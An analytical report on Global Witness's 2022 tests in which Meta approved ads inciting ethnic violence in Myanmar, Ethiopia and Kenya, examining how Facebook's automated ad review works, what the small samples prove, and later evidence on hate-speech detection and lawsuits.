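# Global Witness's 2022 tests of Facebook's hate-speech screening in Myanmar, Ethiopia and Kenya

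## How Facebook screens ads and how the tests worked

In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted ads to Facebook that called for ethnic violence. Facebook's owner, Meta, approved all eight ads in Burmese and all twelve in Amharic, then two more in Amharic a week later. In the end it also approved all twenty in Swahili and English. Global Witness deleted the ads before their start dates, so no Facebook user saw them.

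The Digital Threats to Democracy team at Global Witness, a human rights group, ran the tests. From the second test on, Global Witness worked with Foxglove, a British legal non-profit that, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook, Kenya, and the threat of political violence*, scrutinises how technology companies and governments deal with each other. Global Witness used the results to argue for regulation of the large platforms, so it had an interest in the outcome. But its evidence was Meta's own notice to the advertiser, and after the Ethiopian test Meta conceded that it should not have approved the ads.

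### The rules and the review

Everything on Facebook, paid or unpaid, falls under the Community Standards, Meta's rules on what may appear there. In 2022 these defined hate speech as a direct attack on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, because of a protected characteristic such as race, ethnicity or religious affiliation. Attacks included violent or dehumanising speech, harmful stereotypes, expressions of contempt, claims that a group is inferior and calls to exclude or segregate it. Global Witness quoted the definition in its report on Myanmar, *Facebook approves adverts containing hate speech inciting violence and genocide* (2022), which is available online from Progressive Voice Myanmar. Meta has since renamed the category "hateful conduct". It also changed its content rules in early 2025 to allow more derogatory language, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms report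 to EU regulators under DSA*, though its ad rules still forbid attacks on people for their ethnicity or religion. The test ads clearly met the 2022 definition. Some called for the killing of an ethnic group, and others compared its members to animals.

An advertiser on Facebook supplies the image, video or text, chooses an audience and a landing page (the page the ad links to), and sets a start date. Meta then checks the ad against its rules, a step known as ad review. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the review starts automatically before the ad runs and usually ends within 24 hours. Meta may check the ad's images, video, text, targeting and landing page, as well as the advertiser's account. If Meta finds a violation, it rejects the ad, and the advertiser can ask for another review or edit the ad and submit it as a new one. If Meta finds no violation, it notifies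 the advertiser that the ad may run, which is the approval Global Witness was waiting for.

Automated tools do most of the screening, and did at the time of the tests. In an explainer published in the spring of 2021, which Social Media Today and Megwai (2021) both quoted, Facebook called its review "largely automated". Staff built and trained the systems but looked at ads only "in some cases", and played a larger part when an advertiser contested a decision. An ad that passed at the first attempt might therefore never have been seen by a person.

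Meta may review an approved ad again at any time, including once it is live, and acknowledges that its process may not detect every violation. Meta's *Facebook Report March 2026* (2026), a filing under the EU's code on disinformation, also describes an "automatic 24-hour hold on distribution" for every ad, followed by monitoring.

### From picture to verdict

The Burmese and Amharic ads were images. *‘Now is the time to kill’*, Global Witness's report on Ethiopia, describes the Amharic ones as text on a plain background. A program receives an image as a grid of pixels, so software had to extract the words before any other software could check them for hate speech.

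*Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2018) describes the system Facebook used that year to find and transcribe text in images, as does Facebook's blog post for engineers, also called *Rosetta* (2018). A quick filter first estimates how likely an image is to contain text. If the estimate is high enough, a detection network marks rectangles that probably hold words and gives each a confidence score. The program crops the rectangles, scales them to a height of 32 pixels and passes them together to a recognition network, which computes the most probable character at every position along the width of each. The program then merges repeated characters, drops the blanks and outputs a word for each rectangle.

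The system handled more than a billion images a day, and Facebook fed the extracted words to other models, including some meant to detect hate speech "in various languages". *Improving Rotated Text Detection with Rotation Region Proposal Networks* (2018), which describes an upgrade to Rosetta, lists policy-violating ads among the things the upgrade should help to catch.

Text extraction is more likely to fail in some scripts than in others. Facebook named Arabic and Hindi among the languages that Rosetta supported. It also warned that using one model for many languages ran "the risk of being mediocre for each language", and that hand-labelled images were hard to get for many languages. Burmese and Amharic each have their own script. If the recognition step garbles a Burmese sentence, the next program receives nonsense, which it is unlikely to flag as hate speech. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet,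 as English does, so this explanation is weaker for the Kenyan ads.

The next program is a classifier, a machine-learning model that scores how likely a piece of content is to break a given rule. It learns from examples that human reviewers have already labelled, so languages with few reviewers are at a disadvantage. Someone has to set the thresholds that determine what happens at each score. Two Meta managers, King and Gotimer (2020), explained in *How We Review Content* that, for content in general, the systems may remove content when they are "near-certain" of a violation and pass less certain cases to people. With invented numbers, an ad that scores 0.97 might be rejected automatically, one at 0.70 might go to a reviewer, and one at 0.30 would pass. Lower thresholds stop more hate speech but also more harmless ads, so the company has to choose how many of each kind of mistake it will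 accept.

Meta also uses matching, which compares new content with material that it has already found to break its rules. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) states that matching works on text as well as images and catches near-identical copies. If Meta had removed a sentence as a post, matching could in principle catch it when it reappeared in an image, but only if the extraction step had read it correctly.

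This is a general account, and outsiders cannot establish how closely ad review followed it in 2022. Global Witness complained in its first report that Facebook "reveals little about how it's done in practice", and the statistics Meta has published since do not provide that information. In its report for the EU, Meta measures the accuracy of automated enforcement by the share of automated actions it later reversed, which was 4.1 percent across Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. That figure reflects some wrongful removals but excludes hate speech that the tools missed.

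### The procedure

Global Witness followed much the same steps in each country. It collected real examples of hate speech, taking those for Myanmar from a UN fact-finding mission's report and those for Ethiopia from groups that document such posts on Facebook. It used clear language and avoided coded expressions to make the test as easy as possible for Meta to pass. For Kenya, it set up an innocuous account and a page that looked like a current affairs outlet, as Nation's *How undercover probe caught Facebook napping on Kenya elections* recounts. It then submitted each example as an ad scheduled for a future date, recorded Meta's decision and deleted the ad.

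Global Witness did not label the Burmese and Amharic ads as political. Meta requires advertisers to get authorisation before running ads about social issues, elections or politics, so a label would have triggered a further check. The tests therefore measured how Facebook screens ads submitted without that label, which is presumably how a person trying to spread hate speech would also submit them.

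Global Witness chose ads because it did not want to publish hate speech itself. Ordinary posts go live at once, so testing with posts would have exposed people to calls to murder in countries where such calls had preceded killings. An ad is reviewed first and can be removed before anyone sees it. The review also produces an explicit decision, whereas a post that stays up may have passed a check or never had one. Global Witness did not suggest that paid ads were the main channel for hate speech in Myanmar. After it told Meta which accounts it had used, Meta banned them, according to Global Witness' *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on widespread and repeated failures* (2023), a complaint to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions.

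With this design, an approval shows very little about why the ad passed. The extraction step may have misread the script. The classifier may have given the words a low score, or a high score that still fell short of the threshold. Meta may also have had no working classifier for that language in ad review. Global Witness could have distinguished between some of these possibilities by also submitting the same sentences as typed text, but it reported no such comparison.

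An approval also does not show whether a person looked at the ad. WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech* describes the tests as a check on detection "either via artificial intelligence or human moderators". Facebook approved the two additional Amharic ads within hours, which is consistent with an automated decision but does not prove one. Because Global Witness deleted all the ads before their start date, the tests cannot show whether a later review would have stopped them, a point Meta made in its defence.

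### From ads to posts

Most of what people see on Facebook is organic posts, ordinary content that users publish without paying for its distribution. Global Witness wanted to draw a conclusion about those too. From the Ethiopian test on, it argued as follows:

1. Meta says that it holds ads to an "even stricter" standard than organic posts.
2. Meta approved ads that contained plain hate speech.
3. Meta is therefore even less likely to detect the same hate speech in a post.

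Nobody disputes the approvals. The trouble is in the word "standard", which can refer to the rules or to how well Meta enforces them.

"Even stricter" is correct as a description of the rules. The ads section of Meta's *Community Standards* describes the standards as "a baseline for our ads policies", and Meta adds further prohibitions for ads, including a ban on profanity. But the argument depends on ad review catching at least as much hate speech as the checks on posts do, which stricter rules do not guarantee. In the Kenyan test, for example, Meta first rejected the English ads under its policy on grammar and profanity, then approved the same calls to violence once Global Witness had corrected the grammar and removed the swear words.

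The assumption still has some merit, because Meta reviews every ad before it runs, while a post can spread before anyone checks it. But Meta can gather more evidence about a post while it stays up. Users can report it, and King and Gotimer list virality among the factors that move content up the queue for human review. An unpublished ad has no audience, so it can't be reported or go viral.

The most direct evidence on the question concerns pornography. AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) reported more than 3,000 pornographic ads that Meta had approved and distributed within a year, with over 8 million impressions in the EU. Meta removed identical material when ordinary accounts posted it. AI Forensics concluded that Meta has the technology to detect such content but does not apply it equally to advertisers. In a statement included in Kowatek's *Meta allowed pornographic ads that break its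 content moderation rules* (2025), a Meta spokesperson replied that the company prohibits nudity and sexual activity in both ads and posts and was removing the content it had been shown.

This material passed as an ad but failed as a post, the reverse of what we would expect from Global Witness's reasoning. That is a serious problem for using the ad tests to draw conclusions about posts.

AI Forensics' comparison shows that ad review can approve an image that the checks on posts catch, so an ad's approval is an unreliable guide to what would happen to the same content in a post. It doesn't show that ad review is the weaker filter overall, because AI Forensics started with ads that had already passed review. If each filter caught nine in ten pornographic images and their mistakes were unrelated, the checks on posts would still catch nine in ten of the ads that review had missed.

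Pornography may also be a poor stand-in for hate speech. Based on the removal figures in the Meta report, automation accounted for about 94 percent of Facebook's removals of posts for nudity and sexual activity in the EU in the first half of 2025, compared with about 49 percent for hateful conduct and about 11 percent for violence and incitement. AI Forensics therefore found the gap it did under a rule that Meta enforces on posts almost entirely by machine. The automated checks on posts may have had much less of an advantage with hate speech in Amharic.

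More recent findings cast doubt on whether ad review is a strict filter, though they don't compare ads with posts. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 ads since February 2026 for websites that promise to undress people in photos. Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of them, but only after they had appeared.

Global Witness had assumed less in its Myanmar report, arguing only that it was reasonable to expect Meta to apply its hate-speech detection to ads as well as posts, since ads must obey the Community Standards. This argument is better, and it does not depend on the phrase "even stricter". But Global Witness still treated ads and posts as roughly interchangeable routes, which the pornography comparison gives some reason to doubt.

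The Amharic sentences also provide evidence about Facebook posts, independent of the ad tests. All twelve came from posts that people had found, archived and reported as violations. Seven had disappeared from the platform by the time Global Witness published its findings, and five were still there.

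## Myanmar: eight ads in Burmese, March 2022

Global Witness ran its first test in Myanmar, where UN investigators had already linked Facebook to mass violence against the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority from Rakhine State in the west of the country. In August 2017, after an attack by Rohingya insurgents, the army began what it called a clearance campaign in Rakhine, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN's top court, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. According to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026), the court found that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya, and it ordered the state to pay compensation.

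### Facebook's role and Meta's promises

Facebook was effectively the internet for many people in Myanmar. Phone companies let customers use it without paying for data, as the Associated Press's *‘Kill more’: Facebook fails to detect hate against Rohingya* (2022) recounts. Local advocates repeatedly warned Facebook that hate speech against the Rohingya was spreading on its platform. In March 2018, Marzuki Darusman, chair of the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar, said social media had "substantively contributed" to acrimony and conflict among the public.

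In its report later that year, the Mission called social media's role "significant". According to Irving's *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*, the Mission also used a Facebook post by the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, as evidence of planning and genocidal intent. The Mission regretted that Facebook would not provide data on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar.

Facebook's own software probably made things worse. Amnesty International's *Myanmar*, a press release from September 2022, describes a 2014 attempt to calm users with stickers they could place under hateful posts, with messages such as "Think before you share". The ranking algorithms treated the stickers as a sign that people liked a post, and showed the post to more people.

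The International Court of Justice also held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts, according to LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026). In a social-media post on the day of the ruling, Staschen (2026) quoted a sentence from the judgment saying that the army spread hatred through a "Facebook military network". The case was between The Gambia and Myanmar, so the ruling does not settle whether Meta is liable.

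Facebook responded to the Mission's report on the day it came out, saying it had been "too slow to act" and removing 18 accounts and 52 pages, including Min Aung Hlaing's. In late 2018, when it published an assessment it had commissioned of its own role, it went further, conceding that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence", as The Diplomat quotes it. Global Witness wrote in 2022 that Facebook had admitted playing "a role in inciting violence", which is a stronger admission than the company's statement that it had not done enough to stop others from inciting it.

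According to the notes to the Global Witness report on Progressive Voice Myanmar, Facebook had two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015, 60 reviewers for the country's languages in mid-2018 and 99 by the end of that year, and expanded further up to 2021. Facebook also said that it was investing "heavily" in software to flag hate speech proactively, and in 2020 it reported progress. After reviewing internal files that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, the Associated Press concluded that the company had stepped up its efforts but never fully developed the tools it needed.

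More reviewers would have helped with ads mainly indirectly, because a Burmese classifier could learn from their decisions on posts.

### The eight ads and Meta's answer

Facebook approved all eight ads, which used sentences that Global Witness took from the Mission's report. Some called for killing Rohingya, and others compared them to animals. Others called for excluding or segregating them, including one that claimed the Rohingya are not citizens and that Myanmar must protect itself from a Muslim invasion.

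Several of the examples came from old Facebook posts, and the Mission had published its report more than three years earlier. The result is worse for Meta because it could have used that report to check a Burmese hate-speech detector.

Global Witness also argued that most of the ads, if published, would have breached the international convention against racial discrimination, which the United States and Ireland have ratified and Myanmar has not. But the convention binds states, and Meta's clearer failure was that it had not applied its own rules.

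Global Witness put its findings to Meta before publication and got no reply. Rafael Frankel, Meta's director of public policy for emerging markets in the Asia-Pacific region, did email a statement to the Associated Press. He said Meta had built a dedicated team of Burmese speakers, banned the Tatmadaw (Myanmar's armed forces), disrupted networks that manipulated public debate and acted on harmful misinformation. He said Meta had also invested in Burmese-language technology to reduce the amount of rule-breaking content. He added that this work drew on the findings of the UN Mission.

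Frankel neither disputed nor explained the result in the statement. Banning the army removes one important group of speakers, but it doesn't help software judge what an unknown advertiser has written. The Burmese-language technology is more relevant, but Frankel did not say whether ad review used it, whether it could read Burmese text in an image, or how much hate speech it caught. Meta also refused to tell the news agency how many of its moderators could read Burmese.

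Global Witness replied in its 2023 complaint to Meta's Oversight Board that it did not doubt Meta had taken such steps. But Meta had taken them before the tests, so they had evidently not been enough.

### Is eight enough?

Rosie Sharpe, a campaigner at Global Witness, acknowledged that eight "isn't a very big number", but thought it fair to conclude that the "overwhelming majority" of hate speech would probably get through, since Facebook had accepted every ad. Meta did not mention the sample size in its statement on Myanmar. After Global Witness's tests in the United States later in 2022, however, it called the ads a "very small sample" and unrepresentative of the political ads it reviews every day.

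We can work out how much eight approvals show. Suppose that Facebook approves a share *p* of ads like these, and that each decision is independent of the others. The chance that all eight pass is then *p*⁸. If Facebook approved only half of such ads, eight approvals in a row would happen once in 256 tries. The chance rises with *p*, and it reaches 5 percent when

*p* = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69.

If the true pass rate were below about 69 percent, Facebook would have had less than a 5 percent chance of approving all eight ads. This figure is the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the pass rate.

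Eight approvals out of eight are enough to rule out a filter that works tolerably well on this material. They don't quite establish Sharpe's "overwhelming majority", because a filter that stopped one ad in four would still let all eight through about 10 percent of the time. Global Witness would have needed 59 approvals and no rejections to raise the lower bound on the approval rate to 95 percent.

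Meta's comparison with the number of ads it reviews is irrelevant, because eight random draws from a million ads are about as informative as eight from a billion. Its complaint that the sample was unrepresentative is much stronger, because Global Witness did not choose its ads at random. It took plain and extreme sentences from one UN report and turned them into images. The 69 percent figure therefore applies only to image ads containing explicit hate speech against the Rohingya, in Burmese, in early 2022, and only if we treat the eight as a fair draw from a larger pool of similar ads. It can't be extended to typed text, coded insults or hate speech in general.

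The assumption that the eight results were independent is also doubtful. If Facebook's software could not read Burmese in images, all eight ads passed for the same reason, and a hundred more would have passed too. If a fault had instead switched off the hate-speech check for a day, all eight would also have passed, but the test would be very weak evidence about any other day. The eight ads would then count as a single observation, for which the same formula gives a lower bound of only 5 percent. A brief fault is unlikely, however, because Facebook also approved the Ethiopian and Kenyan ads a few months later.

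Global Witness made three points in reply to Meta's objection. The first was that its selection favoured Meta, because real hate speech is often less direct and so harder to detect. This is probably true of the wording, but putting the words in images may have made them harder to detect.

Global Witness also said that it had submitted more than 100 ads across all its investigations, which makes a fluke less likely. But that total includes election disinformation ads in the United States, some of which Meta rejected, so it can't make the estimate for Burmese more precise.

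Global Witness said that outsiders cannot run a much larger test because they would need many Facebook accounts, which Meta does not permit. Meta itself could run thousands of Burmese sentences, some hateful and some harmless, through its ad review and publish how many of each kind passed.

### Burmese hate speech in posts, 2025 to 2026

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on ordinary posts. From August 2025 to July 2026, the advocacy group looked for hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. It counted a post only if it judged that international human rights law would allow or require restricting it. It assessed posts using the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN framework that weighs the context, the speaker's position and intent, the content, its reach and the likelihood of harm. The group found 612 such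 posts, 232 of them on Facebook.

It watched each Facebook post for a month without doing anything. It then reported the posts that were still up, using ordinary accounts inside Myanmar, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

| Stage | Posts that disappeared | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| One month without intervention | 132 | 100 (43%) |
| After the group's reports | 3 | 97 (42%) |
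| After its appeals | 13 | 84 (36%) |

Facebook accepted 3 percent of the reports and 15 percent of the appeals. Most rejections came after exactly 96 or 120 hours for reports and exactly 156 hours for appeals, while acceptances showed no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar says Facebook may automatically reject reports that have waited too long, but acknowledges that batch processing or another routine could also explain the timing.

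Over half of the Facebook posts targeted the Rohingya. Three quarters contained slurs or mockery, and 61 percent accused a whole group of people of being criminals, terrorists or a threat. Only 1 percent, or two or three posts, incited imminent physical harm, and all of those stayed online. The figure is low partly because the research group reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of its data. The omitted posts were all incitement, but the research group states that including them would not have changed the order of the categories.

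A filter that looks for explicit threats would miss most of this. It might also miss material that leads directly to violence. In October 2026, attackers in Malaysia threw Molotov cocktails at a Rohingya settlement. Police believe two viral Facebook clips triggered the attack, according to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026). The clips appeared to show young Rohingya insulting Malays and challenging them to a fight, so software that searched for attacks on the Rohingya would have found none in the clips' words. One of the men shown says someone misused his photo to make them.

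The study's sample does not represent all hate speech in Myanmar, because the group found posts through keyword searches, recommendations and tips from other organisations. In its summary, the group credits Facebook with deleting over half of the posts in the first month, but it is more careful in its section on limitations. Facebook shows the same notice whatever the reason for a post's disappearance, so some users may have deleted their own. The study may also undercount removals by Facebook's software, because the group would probably never have seen posts that were removed within minutes.

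### The cut in proactive detection

All of this happened after January 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced an approach of "more speech, fewer mistakes", under which automated systems would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations. Human Rights Myanmar cites Meta's global figures for Facebook, which show that removals for violence and incitement fell from 11.5 million in the second half of 2024 to 1.4 million in the second half of 2025. Removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million to 2.5 million over the same period. The share that Meta found proactively fell from 98 percent to between 71 and 81 percent for violence and incitement, and from 95 percent to between 66 and 74 percent for hateful conduct.

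These figures imply that the whole drop came from proactive detection. Removals for violence and incitement that began with a user's report rose from about 0.2 million to between 0.3 and 0.4 million. Total removals in this category fell by more than those for hateful conduct (88 percent against 80), although a policy of focusing on severe violations should have protected the category.

Part of the drop in removals is presumably due to fewer mistaken removals, which Meta had said it wanted, and part is due to its looser rules on derogatory language. The figures are also global, and Meta still publishes none for Myanmar, eight years after the UN Mission regretted the lack of them. Human Rights Myanmar therefore does not claim that the change caused what it observed, and it has no data of its own from an earlier year for comparison.

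We also can't conclude from its 57 percent and the ad test's zero out of eight that Facebook has become better at detecting hate speech in Burmese. Unlike the ads, the posts were public for a month, during which other users could report them and the people who posted them could take them down. The ads included open calls for killing, while the posts were mostly slurs and accusations. A fair comparison would need the same sentences as both ads and posts at the same time, which would mean publishing hate speech.

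### The Rohingya claims against Meta

In February 2021 Meta refused a request from Rohingya refugee groups to fund a $1 million education project in the camps. That December refugees sued Meta in the United Kingdom and the United States, seeking at least $150 billion in the American case. In September 2022 Amnesty International listed the British suit as active, along with a complaint under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the American case on 28 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026). The court held in *Jane Doe 1; Jane Doe 2 v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Section 230, the law that shields online companies from liability for what their users publish, covers both recommending posts and failing to moderate them. Two of the three judges agreed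 only because precedent bound them, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and in June 2026 Meta was opposing that request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

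## Ethiopia: fourteen ads in Amharic, June 2022

In November 2020, war broke out between Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which governed the northern region of Tigray. The fighting killed thousands of people and drove millions from their homes before a peace agreement in November 2022. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the truce has since collapsed.

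Fewer than one in ten Ethiopians used Facebook, by Meta's count, but those who did relied on it for news of the war. In December 2021 Meta's Oversight Board cited briefings from experts who said that Ethiopian media hardly covered the conflict areas and that people shared information about the war on Facebook. PBS's *Facebook’s system approved dehumanizing hate speech* reports that in November 2021 Meta removed a post in which the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, urged citizens to "bury" the Tigrayan forces threatening the capital.

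### What Meta said it could detect

*Facebook's Lack of Content Control Stokes Violence in Ethiopia* (allAfrica, 2021) reports that the whistleblower Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021. She said Facebook was "literally fanning ethnic violence" in Ethiopia. According to the International Crisis Group, her documents showed that the algorithm behind 97 percent of Facebook's hate-speech removals could not adequately detect hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, the country's most widely used languages. Rest of World, which also saw the files, reported that Facebook had acknowledged in 2020 that it lacked sufficient capacity to moderate Amharic.

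A month after the testimony, two Meta managers gave a very different account. In *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia*, Ndegwa and Smith (2021) wrote that Meta could review content in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, and had technology to identify hate speech in Amharic and Oromo before anyone reported it. They called these efforts "industry-leading".

The Council on Foreign Relations, by contrast, states that Facebook still had no hate-speech classifiers for Ethiopia in late 2021. Part of the disagreement may be about dates, since Meta could have built classifiers after the internal complaints of 2020. *From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026) says that Haugen herself reported that Meta's classifiers covered two of Ethiopia's six most-spoken languages, which fits Meta's account. Meta therefore probably had some kind of Amharic classifier by the time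 of the test, though this does not show how well it worked.

The one statistic Ndegwa and Smith offered was that Meta acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia on Facebook and Instagram between May and October 2021, and found about 98 percent of them before users reported them. The 98 percent covers only the content that Meta acted on, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech Meta missed. It would be the same whether Ethiopians posted 100,000 hateful items in those six months and Meta caught nearly all of them, or they posted a million and Meta missed about nine in ten.

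### Twelve sentences that users had already reported

Global Witness published its results in June 2022, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported them on June 9. An independent researcher, Dagim Afework Mekonnen, had collected Amharic hate speech from Facebook, and Global Witness chose twelve of the worst examples, four against each of Ethiopia's three main ethnic groups: the Amhara, the Oromo and the Tigrayans. Some called for killing or starving people or for "cleansing" them from an area, and others compared them to animals. Facebook approved all twelve, so its screening missed hate speech against more than one side in the war.

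The Burmese sentences had appeared in a UN report that Meta could have used. In Ethiopia, Meta had more direct notice, because users had reported all twelve original posts to Facebook. Seven of the posts were no longer on the platform. If Meta's reviewers removed them, the company approved ads containing sentences it had already decided broke its rules.

Matching against known violations is meant to catch content that has already been removed. To stop one of these ads, Meta would have had to store the sentence when it removed the original post, then check new ads against the stored text. Global Witness put each example on a plain background, so the software would also have had to read the Amharic correctly from the image. Even then, a system that looks for near-identical copies could have missed a sentence taken from a longer post. Meta has not disclosed whether it used text matching on Amharic,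 or on ads, in 2022.

Facebook approved as ads the seven sentences that had disappeared as well as the five that were still online. This is some evidence that earlier removals did not reliably inform ad review, since otherwise Facebook should have rejected at least some of the seven. It is not conclusive because Global Witness does not say who removed the posts, and some users may have deleted their own.

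The five posts that stayed up suggest a problem outside ad review. Users had reported them, so either nobody at Meta assessed the reports or someone did and left the posts up. When a reviewer wrongly leaves a post up, the mistake can also make the software less accurate, because a classifier that learns from reviewers' decisions would learn to treat the post's wording as acceptable.

### The repeat, and Meta's defence

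Before publishing, Global Witness told Meta that Facebook had approved the twelve ads. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that the ads broke the company's rules and that approving them had been a mistake. A week later, Global Witness submitted two more ads containing real examples of Amharic hate speech, and Facebook approved both within hours.

A week is too short to build a better Amharic classifier, but Meta could have stopped the next ad by having someone who reads Amharic review every ad with text in the language. The same spokesperson said Meta had added staff with local expertise, and so few people in Ethiopia use Facebook that the number of ads was presumably manageable. Either Meta took no such step that week or the step didn't work.

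The repeat test showed that Meta had still not fixed its screening of Amharic ads a week after a specific warning that it accepted as correct. By the calculation used for the Burmese ads, fourteen approvals in a row put the pass rate for ads like these at 81 percent or more. Rosa Curling, Foxglove's director, told the Associated Press that the only possible conclusion was that "there's nobody home". That goes too far, since somebody had probably removed at least some of the original posts.

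Meta said in its defence that "both machines and people make mistakes", which is why it can review ads several times, including once they are live. Any filter will miss some ads, but that can't explain why Meta's missed every ad in the test.

Global Witness deleted the ads before Meta could review them again, and a later review might have caught some of them. But the same software run on the same image will probably give the same answer, so a second check needs new information. The most obvious new evidence is a report from a user, who by then has seen the ad. Advertisers also pay for immediate reach, so many others may have seen it too.

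User reports are a poor signal of hate speech in Ethiopia. Chala interviewed 20 Ethiopian fact-checkers and people who respond to hate speech online, and they described rival groups reporting each other's posts as a political weapon. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an Amharic ad broke the rules just because it drew a burst of complaints.

The harm a live ad does before Meta removes it depends on its content. A call to kill a named man, with his address, could get him killed within hours. Abuse of a whole ethnic group probably does its harm more slowly, through repetition, so removing it on the first day would prevent much of the damage. The test ads attacked groups, which supports Meta's case somewhat, although several called for killing in the middle of a war. Later review makes sense as a backstop to a filter that catches most hate speech, but for these fourteen ads it would have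 been the only working check.

### Amharic detection since 2022

Nobody outside Meta has measured how well its Amharic classifier performs, but researchers have tested publicly available tools, and the results give some idea of what is technically possible.

Chala's audit, published in September 2026, used 470 Amharic posts from Facebook, X and TikTok. Human coders had labelled 331 of them as hate speech. Perspective API, a widely used classifier from Google, did not accept Amharic text. When Chala gave it human translations into English, it caught about 11 percent of the hate speech in the posts it scored. A model built for Amharic missed 147 of the 331 hateful posts, or 44 percent. The best result came from a model for African languages that Chala had trained further on the Amharic part of *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of labelled posts, and it missed 119, or 36 percent.

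These tools are far from good, but they are much better than the screening Global Witness encountered. A filter that missed 36 percent of hateful ads, with independent errors, would let fourteen through in a row less than once in a million attempts. The tools had an easier task in one respect, because they received typed text while Facebook had to read an image. The comparison also uses training data from 2025. But Facebook's task was easier in another respect, because Global Witness had picked blatant examples, and much of the hate speech on Ethiopian social media is indirect.

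Chala's best model also flagged 20 of the 139 harmless posts, about 14 percent, and 17 of those 20 were counterspeech, meaning posts that answer or condemn hatred. This error rate is a bigger problem when hate speech is rare than in a sample where most posts are hateful. If one ad in a thousand were hateful, then out of 100,000 ads the model would catch 64 of the 100 hateful ones and wrongly flag more than 14,000 others. The true number of wrong flags would be lower, since an ad for shoes is easier to clear than a political argument. Still, to avoid so many wrong flags, a company might set its threshold so high that hate speech passes, unless it pays people to check what the software flags.

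General-purpose language models did worse in tests from 2025. Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, gave ten models 1,000 Amharic comments from TikTok and YouTube, half of them hateful. The models labelled between 43 and 54 percent of the comments correctly, and guessing would give 50 percent. The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of hateful posts that a model catches with the share of its flags that are right, with 100 being perfect. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 30 in Amharic and 88 in English. Mistral-7B, a small model, had the best Amharic score, 67, because it labelled almost every comment as hateful.

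GPT-4o dates from 2024 and most of the others were small, so we can't infer from these results what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The researchers also didn't train any of the models on Amharic hate speech, and such training seems to matter a great deal. In *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025), a model trained on AfriHate's labelled posts scored 73.5 on its Amharic test, and 78.6 after additional training on ordinary social media text.

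Global Witness had argued that if Facebook did this badly in Ethiopia's main language, it would do worse in the smaller ones. Chala's figures for Oromo seem to support this, since the best model missed 221 of 266 hateful posts, or 83 percent. AfriHate includes Oromo, although Chala blames the result on a lack of Oromo data there. The model in *AfroXLMR-Social* scored 67.2 on AfriHate's Oromo data, and 74.1 after the additional training. Chala had trained the audited model only on Amharic, so its poor results in Oromo mainly show that skill in one language doesn't carry over to another.

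### The Oversight Board's review and the Nairobi lawsuit

The Oversight Board had already recommended an independent human rights review of Meta's work in Ethiopia, and in June 2022 Global Witness called on Meta to carry it out and publish the findings. It is unclear whether Meta ever did. In a later statement about government requests to remove content in Ethiopia, Meta pointed to its annual human rights reports, which include case studies from the country, but those are the company's own accounts rather than an independent review.

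A lawsuit in Kenya has put more pressure on the company. In October 2021, Facebook posts named Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, and accused him of links to the TPLF. They included his photo and workplace, according to Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023). On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he asked Facebook to remove the posts and that it ignored him.

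On 14 December 2022 Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court, together with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, and Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty whom Facebook posts had falsely called a TPLF agent. They chose Kenya because a contractor in Nairobi moderated Facebook content for much of Africa, including posts in Amharic. They argue that Facebook's algorithm recommended incitement, and that Meta failed to remove it and discriminates against African users by protecting them less. They want an apology, more moderators for the relevant languages, changes to the algorithm and two compensation funds. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) puts the funds' total at £1.8 billion (about $2.4 billion).

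Global Witness is an interested party in the case, but its ad test is not evidence for the central claim. The plaintiffs allege that Facebook spread posts that were already public. The test measured whether Facebook would accept ads, which it never showed to anyone. Facebook could have had a perfect ad filter and still promoted the posts about Meareg Amare. The closest link between the test and the case is that one of the proposed funds would cover victims of sponsored posts, which advertisers pay to distribute.

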